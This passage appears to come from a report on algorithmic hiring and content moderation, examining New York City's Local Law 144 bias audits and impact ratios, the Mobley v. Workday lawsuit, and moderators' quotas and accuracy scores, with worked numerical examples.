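An employer could also be sincerely mistaken about how its managers use a score. In the University of Washington experiment, some participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant still made different choices after seeing them. The UK test depends on whether a person had real influence over the particular decision, but in New York an employer can rely on its own description of the process unless the city investigates.

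The law needs some boundary, since a score that barely affects a decision may not justify a yearly audit. The department narrowed its definition after employers, software developers and advocacy groups commented on the first draft. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition. A test based on how often the final decision matches the score would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover managers who agree with a good score after careful review.

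### How few employers published audits

The first large search for audits took place about five months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An employer could also have notified candidates by email, or completed an audit and illegally withheld it. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The city keeps no public register of audits that could settle the question.

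Later searches did not find many more. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking and, by early November 2024, had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but they found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The city can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published disparity could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing, so the published audits probably make the software in use look fairer than it is.

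### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the department's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%). White applicants have the highest selection rate of any group, and dividing the Black applicants' rate by theirs gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

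Readers of these audits often compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies use to decide when a difference in selection rates deserves investigation. Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold. Another example in the rules has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants on a test of "culture fit", and an employer with that result would only have to publish it.

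Some tools give each candidate a score without selecting anyone. For these, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of men and 5% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and account for the cut-offs employers actually use.

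An impact ratio also doesn't measure how many decisions are wrong. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group, but it would reject good candidates as often as bad ones. Employers therefore need to know both whether a tool predicts performance and whether it selects groups at similar rates.

### What the audit misses when managers choose

A tool can have an acceptable impact ratio while the hiring process as a whole does not. In the invented example below, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The tool advances half of the men and 45% of the women, and managers then choose from those it advanced.

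| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advances | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Managers choose from those advanced | 200 of 500 (40%) | 126 of 450 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Whole process | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 126 of 1,000 (12.6%) | 0.63 |

The ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at the two stages (0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63). An audit of the tool would report 0.90, which is above 0.8. The published summary would omit the managers' decisions, which cause most of the disparity.

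Managers can also offset a tool's bias. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, its ratio is 0.70. If managers then choose 28% of those men and 40% of those women, 14% of all the men and 14% of all the women succeed, but the audit would make the process look unequal. Equal results would not prove that the managers had picked the right people, as the European Commission's experiment showed when participants reduced the AI's bias mostly by ignoring its advice.

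An auditor could read the rules as allowing a broader audit that includes a manager's choice of whom to interview. The rules define the selection rate partly by who moves forward in the hiring process, and one example counts the women an employer selects for an interview "after use of an AEDT", the law's abbreviation for a covered tool. However, Gerchick and colleagues describe the required figure as the rate at which a tool automatically selects people, and they recommend that future audits also examine how tools interact with human decision-makers.

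An employer could do this fairly easily by counting how many people in each group apply, pass the screen and get through the managers' review. Those counts would show where a disparity arises, though not why. The managers in the table might be prejudiced, or they might be using a criterion that fewer women in this group of applicants meet.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found that 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8.

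The two figures are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. The department's template for a selection tool has 23 (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations). If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8. Many of the groups are also small, so a few decisions can change their ratios substantially. A single ratio below 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is biased.

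Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits left out far more people for this reason than they included. The rules require employers to report how many people the auditor left out, but not how the software treated them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with missing demographic data could change a group's selection rate. If there are x such applicants, the rate could be as low as the group's known selections divided by (its known applicants + x), or as high as (its known selections + x) divided by that same total. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 90 of 200 women (45%), but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 30% (90/300) and the impact ratio would fall from 0.90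 to 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate would be 63% (190/300) and the ratio would rise to 1.27.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% could be. These figures show how few of the reassuring ratios an employer could rely on without knowing more about the missing applicants. Neither figure estimates how many tools are biased.

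Sixteen percent of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit showed nothing about how the software scores people.

The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers. An employer that has already used a tool must contribute its own data to a pooled audit, but the rules set no minimum share. Gerchick and colleagues found several identical results in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling is a plausible explanation and would be legal, but a job seeker reading one of these audits could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

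There is strong evidence that pooling can hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the study that Stanford HAI summarised, analysed 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and software recommended some of the applicants to the employer. Across all jobs, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group had a ratio below 0.8.

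The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact by this standard. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected racial group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

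Most applicants did not state their race, so the true extent of the disparities is uncertain, and the data predate enforcement of the New York law. But the study is better evidence about disparities than most of the published audits, because it covers real recommendations job by job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors calculate ratios for each position. They point out that the city's guidance does not address this problem and that its example audit pools data from multiple employers.

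Employers and vendors sometimes claim more than their audits support. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor whose audit supposedly ensured that its screening was "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The law has still made public some information that employers would otherwise have kept private. Its main weakness as a check on hiring is that employers can meet the publication requirement with data that do not represent their own decisions.

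### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, it concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a fuller account. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

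The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies that had published bias audits. The Comptroller's staff checked that assessment and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. This figure is rough because nobody has established that the potential violations broke the law. One company can have several violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office when deciding on potential violations.

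All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison does not measure how many employers wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them. The Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that might be using covered tools. The department did not routinely follow up such leads and relied mainly on complaints from the public.

The complaints system worked badly too. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information and complaint hotline, posing as people with concerns about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, operators often sent callers to the wrong agency and told one to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

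Even a working hotline would miss many cases, because employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them send candidates no notice. Those candidates, like many in the UK, may not know they have anything to complain about.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt 10 fully and one partly. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records and closer checks of published audits. It also promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations.

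Interviews and demonstrations could be the most useful ways to assess human review, because an investigator who watches managers work could see whether they read the CVs or simply follow the scores. The published summary of a bias audit cannot show this.

However, the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Its resources may be limited, but the lack of evidence means little when the department has rarely looked for any. The Comptroller found that the department was allowed to investigate proactively but rarely did, whereas *Null Compliance* had suggested that the law gives it no power to do so.

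### What changed in 2026

Some websites report that the city amended its rules in 2026, but no amendment appears to have taken effect by late August. In late July, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the adopted rule with its original effective date of 5 July 2023. In late August, the department's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, described the same duties as before.

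The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. It does not change what employers must audit or publish under Local Law 144.

Amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory use of it, according to an August commentary by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Disclosing a disparity is therefore not enough for an employer to comply in Illinois, though it can be under New York's Local Law 144.

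## Mobley v. Workday and the question of who rejected the applicant

Rejected applicants usually can't tell whether a manager read their application, software scored it, or both. Derek Mobley believes that software rejected him, and in February 2023 he sued Workday, the company that supplied it, instead of the employers. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or rejected people without human review. In her main rulings so far, Judge Rita Lin has decided only whether the allegations are plausible enough for the case to continue.

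### What Mobley alleges

Workday sells software that employers use to collect, process and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, met the requirements, and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

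Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* quotes an interview in which Mobley described getting a rejection at about 1:30 on a weekend morning. He wondered who would be reading applications at that hour and concluded that nobody was.

A rejection at night could come from a recruiter who decided during the day and scheduled the email for later. That is unlikely for the Unum application, which Mobley had sent less than an hour earlier. But even a fast automated rejection doesn't require AI, since a wrong answer to a yes-or-no "kill question" can end an application in seconds. The Hewlett Packard rejection came the month after he applied, so its timing doesn't help determine whether a person or software made the decision.

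The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. At the company in the ICO's example, 10,000 people applied for 100 jobs, so the average applicant had a 1% chance. Someone with a 1% chance at each of 100 jobs would get none of them 37% of the time. Mobley's allegation is stronger, because he says he never passed the initial screening. If he had a 10% chance of an interview each time, he would fail 100 times in a row in about one of 38,000 cases. But this assumes the applications were independent, and a weakness in his résumé could have hurt him every time.

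### Workday's defence and when a vendor is an agent

Workday denies discriminating. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Workday argues that if the employer made the decision, the applicant has no claim against a software vendor.

The federal laws Mobley relies on prohibit employers from discriminating and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support his claim that Workday was an agent. Mobley then added details about his applications, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him.

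In the July 2024 order, Lin let the main claims continue. She reasoned that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer hands it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, citing the emails he received at night and Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin found nothing in the law that treats software differently from a person who does the same task.

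She also explained when a vendor is not an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. Workday's software allegedly does more by using AI to recommend some applicants and reject others.

Under this reasoning, the vendor's liability depends on whether its software helps evaluate applicants, not on whether a person is also involved. The vendor may not be liable if its software automatically applies an employer's fixed rule, even when no person reads the application, but it could be an agent if the software scores applicants for a recruiter to consider.

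Lin was concerned that otherwise nobody might be responsible. At a hearing, she asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about the screening. The example is a good argument for holding such a vendor liable, but Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. His remaining federal claims were for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. Applicants can generally bring such claims against the employer too, but suing 100 employers separately would be impractical.

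### What the court treated as common to many employers

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person meets that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

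Workday objected that the collective had no members because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A low score could count as a denied recommendation even if, as Workday maintained, the software cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes part.

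Workday also argued that employers use its features differently. In Lin's view, all the applicants shared the question of whether the AI recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. The applicants could try to answer it with the same evidence, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice need not prove that they would have got the job. Those who want damages may have to show that they were qualified.

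An invented example illustrates each side's position. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people. At each employer, the software gives good scores to 300 of the older applicants and 400 of the younger ones. One employer interviews a quarter of those with good scores and nobody else, so it interviews 75 older and 100 younger applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The other employer ignores the scores and interviews a tenth of each group, for a ratio of 1.00. Across both employers, the ratio is 0.88.

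Lin reasoned that the applicants could use statistics to prove a net effect like this one, even if some employers showed no effect. But the collective would also include older applicants at the second employer, who lost no interviews because of their scores. Workday therefore has a reasonable argument that what recruiters did with the scores matters, at least for deciding who was harmed. The answer could vary between employers, just as reliance on the software differed between the Washington and European Commission experiments.

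The order settled none of this. It only allowed other people to receive notice of the case, and at this stage the applicants had to show little more than that their claims were plausible.

### Notice to applicants and rulings in 2026

Applicants did not know whether Workday's AI had scored them, so the court needed a way to identify who could join the case. Its *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up three stages. Applicants listed the employers they had applied to, and an independent administrator checked them against Workday's list of employers that had used its AI features. Applicants with a match could join. The two sides would then ask the employers whether the software had recommended each person. The applicants would eventually have to prove that it had not recommended them.

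The plaintiffs' lawyers advertised the case on social media, and a press release carried by KCCR gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people joined, a number that a court order confirmed on 7 October. Workday had earlier warned that notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications. That total is for applications rather than people, and it includes applications that Workday's AI never scored.

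Workday lost most of its legal challenges in 2026. In March, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. However, she dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

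On 22 June the judge allowed revised claims under California law, including those of people who live in other states. According to the law firm Duane Morris's podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs alleged that Workday developed and ran its screening tools from California. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed a claim concerning Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

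### The evidence disputed in November 2026

In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering age, sex, disability and race, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. They argue that Workday applies the same screening logic across its customers, according to Duane Morris.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on both filings, lists Workday's main arguments. Workday claims there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

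The lack of age data is a serious problem for an age discrimination claim. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age when identifying people to notify, but the plaintiffs still need figures that link age to the software's results. The lack of evidence about who received a score is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the software never scored these people or that nobody has yet obtained the records.

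Workday also compared outcomes across employers. In statements to the court, plaintiffs described rejection or silence at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not, so fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the AI on them. The comparison weakens any inference from a long run of rejections on Workday's platform, which was an important part of Mobley's case in 2024. It does not show that the AI had no effect, because most applications for most jobs fail anyway. If an AI halved older applicants' chances of an interview from 10% to 5%, nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence.

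Lin plans to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on either motion, no finding that the software discriminated and no settlement.

### The iTutorGroup settlement

It was clearer who made the decision in an earlier case. In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired US-based tutors to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way. The applicant who complained had allegedly submitted the same application twice with different birth dates and was offered an interview only when she appeared younger. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the allegations.

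The alleged rule needed no AI, although news reports often described this as the EEOC's first settlement over AI. It closely resembles Lin's spreadsheet example, in which the employer chooses an age limit and the software applies it, so the employer was the obvious party to sue. Mobley does not claim to know of any such rule. He has to show that a score based on other information puts older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage, and that Workday is responsible.

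The repeated application was persuasive evidence of what caused the rejection because only the birth date had changed. But such a test can't show who made the decision, since a prejudiced recruiter could have produced the same two results.

The EEOC is also now less likely to help applicants with a case like Mobley's. In April 2025, President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims.

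### Records that show whether a person reviewed a rejection

An employer that says a person made the decision can support this with four kinds of record, most of which hiring software can create automatically.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the application, score and rejection | Whether anyone had time to read the application | Whether a late email followed an earlier human decision |
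| Log of opened files | Whether someone opened the application before the rejection, and for how long | Whether they read it carefully |
| Reasons for the rejection | Whether the reviewer considered anything besides the score | Whether they chose a standard reason from a menu |
| Overrides | Whether reviewers ever advance people with low scores | Whether overrides are rare because the software is usually right |

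The records are more useful together. Suppose a recruiter's account rejects all 300 low-scoring applicants for a job in seven minutes, or one every 1.4 seconds. She may have read the applications earlier in the week and then rejected everyone at once. But if the log shows that she had opened only 12 applications, she rejected the other 288 without opening them. Her name on the rejections would then be poor evidence of review, as with the rubber-stamped rejections that the UK regulator described.

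If the reviewer had instead opened all 300 applications for several minutes each and written individual reasons, the employer could show that a person was involved. It could not show that she had reached her own conclusion, because she might have looked for reasons to agree with the score. A system that recorded her opinion before displaying the score would provide better evidence of that, but the employer still would not know whether the rejections were right.

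In Mobley's case, the scores may be easier to obtain than evidence of what recruiters did with them. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. The order on joining the case directs both sides to find out from employers whether the software recommended each person. It does not specifically require them to ask whether anyone opened the application, although applicants could consent to employers disclosing all their records about the application.

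Those logs would help to show whether the scores affected who got an interview, though the plaintiffs may not need them to prove that the scores were biased. The logs could help Workday if they show that recruiters read applications and rejected people for their own reasons, and could hurt its defence if they show mass rejections of unopened files. Some logs may no longer exist, because the age claims go back to September 2020.

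## Content moderators with item quotas and accuracy scores

A log can show whether a recruiter opened an application before rejecting it. Content moderators open items all day, but they may not have enough time to judge each one well. Many have a throughput target, either a required number of items per shift or a maximum average time per item. Many also receive an accuracy score, the share of their sampled decisions that match those of a second checker. Moderators in several countries describe taking shortcuts to meet these targets, and some of the shortcuts lead directly to wrong decisions. Nobody appears to have published how many wrong decisions result.

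### The interview study in India

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 paid moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. They also watched some of the moderators work over a shared screen.

According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 19 seconds per item with no breaks, or 17 with an hour off. In that time, a moderator has to apply long internal rules, often to posts from another continent.

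*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' article about the study, adds that moderators received vague training and had to be at least 95% accurate. Even if the score measured correctness perfectly, a moderator who scored exactly 95% would make 75 wrong decisions per shift.

The study describes moderation as "sensemaking", the process of settling on a workable interpretation of an unclear situation. Moderators drew on patterns they recognised from earlier posts, their own perceptions, knowledge they shared with colleagues, and ways of speeding up the work. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that their decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". Moderators looked for a decision that seemed reasonable, even if a colleague might have decided differently about a similar post. Experienced moderators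 then applied their interpretations to later cases, so shortcuts could become habits.

### How shortcuts lead to particular errors

Moderators in the study first handled the items they could assess quickly and left the complex ones waiting. A complex item that breaks the rules stays online while it waits, which affects users the same way as if a moderator had wrongly decided to keep it.

The number of steps in the software also affected what moderators did. One woman who moderated audio for an Indian platform needed two steps to remove a post or end a live stream, but four to down-rank content (make it less visible). She told the researchers she would never recommend down-ranking because it took too long. They watched her skip items flagged for down-ranking, so impersonations and similar content often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

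On some platforms, the same difference in steps had the opposite result. The University of Queensland reports that moderators were more likely to remove problematic posts than to down-rank them. These posts may well break a rule, but removing them penalizes their authors more harshly than the rule prescribes.

If each of the two extra steps in down-ranking a post took three seconds, they would add six seconds, almost a third of the average time per item. A moderator who down-ranked 100 posts in a shift would lose ten minutes, enough time to review about 31 other items.

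Another shortcut was to do whatever the software suggested. A supervisor had told one moderator of text and images to make sure no words highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. The researchers saw this moderator remove flagged words without considering the context. Under this instruction, a user who quotes a slur to condemn it would lose the post. The software effectively makes the decision, much as it does when a hiring manager rejects every candidate it marks red without reading their applications.

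The moderator was following a supervisor's order to obey the software, although this looks like automation bias. Training moderators to distrust the software would do little good while such orders stand. Some moderators also can't check the software's decisions, because the tools that build the queue often separate a post from the conversation around it. More time per item would not help them.

Over time, moderators also reduced the rules to a short list of dos and don'ts, mostly clear violations that they could remember and apply quickly. This makes subtler violations easy to miss. It could also cause wrongful removals if a moderator remembers that threats are forbidden but forgets an exception for news reports about them.

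Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a searchable rulebook, separate queues for different violations, and the same number of steps for every type of action. A platform could easily test the last change by giving half of its moderators a two-step option for down-ranking and comparing their decisions with those of the other half. Equalizing the steps would remove the reason to prefer one action over another, but moderators would still have 19 seconds per item.

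### Targets and pay in other workplaces

Moderators elsewhere report similar targets, often tied to bonuses. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) draws on interviews with nine people in Colombia who had moderated TikTok videos for the outsourcing company Teleperformance. One had a target of 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. He could earn a bonus of up to 300,000 pesos a month on top of his salary of 1.2 million if he met his targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy. When he once reviewed only 700 videos in a shift, he received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance", which ruled out that month's bonus. A colleague who reviewed longer videos had a lower target of 200 to 250.

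TikTok and Teleperformance both said they were committed to their workers' wellbeing, but neither responded to the detailed allegations. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* reports that Teleperformance moderators in Colombia have since secured a collective agreement, so the 2022 conditions may no longer apply.

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers (people who prepare training data for AI) in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Equidem was mainly investigating harm to workers. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an Equidem investigator quotes a Colombian moderator who handled 700 to 1,000 cases per shift and had to average 7 to 12 seconds on each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is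 less than a full shift. The average times may exclude waiting and other tasks, but the article does not explain the difference.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta told Equidem that it takes support for moderators seriously and requires its contractors to provide trained practitioners on site at all hours. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Remotasks, a data-labelling company, cited an anonymous hotline and other improvements. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did not respond.

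Thirteen current and former moderators of TikTok content in Turkey spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism for *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025). They worked for Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, and had to keep their accuracy at 94% or higher. Fifteen workers were suing Telus, claiming it had fired them for trying to unionise. Telus said the reasons were misconduct, poor performance or staff reductions. One of the fired workers said the company had called him a low performer without giving him a warning.

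Telus said it offered unlimited wellness breaks, but moderators said they had to use their ordinary breaks to see a psychologist. TikTok said its contracts with outsourcing companies require support for workers' wellbeing.

TikTok's own staff in London described comparable pressure in *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026), a report supported by a trade union branch. It is based on 11 interviews from before the company cut moderation jobs there. The target had changed from 1,000 videos a day to 172 an hour, which allows about 21 seconds per video. Moderators had to watch each video in full and mostly played them at double speed. In 21 seconds they could watch 42 seconds of footage, with no time left to make a decision. The report includes no response from TikTok.

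The table lists the targets that moderators reported. The times are averages calculated from those targets and working hours, allowing for two hours of breaks in Colombia but none in India.

| Workplace and year of publication | Target | Time per item | Required accuracy | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various platforms, India (2025) | 1,500 items per shift | 19 seconds | 95% | 16 |
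| TikTok, Colombia (2022) | 900 videos a day | 28 seconds | Not stated | 9 |
| TikTok, Turkey (2025) | Not stated | – | 94% | 13 |
| TikTok, London (2026) | 172 videos an hour | 21 seconds | 90% | 11 |

UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries. Many said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. A moderator in Tunisia reported that the daily video target had more than doubled within a year.

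The same study shows how performance targets can discourage moderators from using a safeguard. Some platforms let moderators blur disturbing images, but moderators said they could not see blurred images well enough to label them precisely. Their measured performance fell, so many stopped using the blur. Moderators might also avoid a rulebook or a "show context" button, because using either takes time that counts against them.

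### Who decides whether a moderator was right

Accuracy scores are supposed to stop moderators from meeting their quotas by guessing. Whether they do depends on how many decisions the company checks and who decides which were correct.

*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), one of the most detailed public descriptions of moderation work, draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, an outsourcing company that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator there made up to 400 decisions a day and about 1,500 a week. The Indian moderators made roughly that weekly total in a single shift. Phoenix had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation when a moderator's daily count fell into the 200s.

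Each week, Facebook selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's decisions at random. A quality assurance worker, also employed by Cognizant and paid a dollar an hour more, reviewed them. Facebook staff then checked some of those reviews to produce the accuracy score. Facebook's target was 95%, and the site was at about 92% when Newton wrote. Moderators said they could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week.

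Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, had an accuracy target of 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). The local newspaper Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the site regularly missed this target. According to The Logic's *The trauma floor*, Facebook responded to the Phoenix report by saying that it required its contractors to provide good facilities, breaks and support, and that it inspected their sites regularly.

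These procedures are now seven years old, but newer accounts describe similar ones. In Turkey, Telus compared moderators' decisions with those of a separate team. In London, quality analysts settled disagreements about posts.

An accuracy score measures agreement with an auditor. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," a Phoenix moderator told Newton. He explained that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

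Errors by the checker can also lower a good moderator's score. Suppose a moderator and a checker each make the right choice between keeping and removing a post 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so they agree in 90.5%. The moderator would score 90.5% and miss a 95% target despite being 95% accurate. If the two find the same posts difficult, they will agree more often, but sometimes on the wrong answer.

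Moderators may sometimes know more than the quality analysts who check their decisions. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that outsourcing companies give more weight to quality analysts than to moderators, even when the moderators have relevant knowledge. A moderator who recognises a local insult may lose points if the analyst does not recognise it.

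Moderators can also be wrong in such disputes. Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions* summarises a 2023 report from Hyderabad, where managers sometimes told moderators to leave up content the moderators would rather have removed, such as animal killings. Those managers may have been applying the platform's rules correctly. For an accuracy score, a decision is correct if it follows the rules, even if it seems wrong to the moderator.

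Software may also help score moderators. A former moderator in Kenya said in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) that disagreeing with automated quality assessments could affect her bonus, shifts and job security. This is one worker's account, but the arrangement would be a serious problem wherever it exists. It would reward moderators with higher scores and pay for leaving errors alone in the software they are employed to correct.

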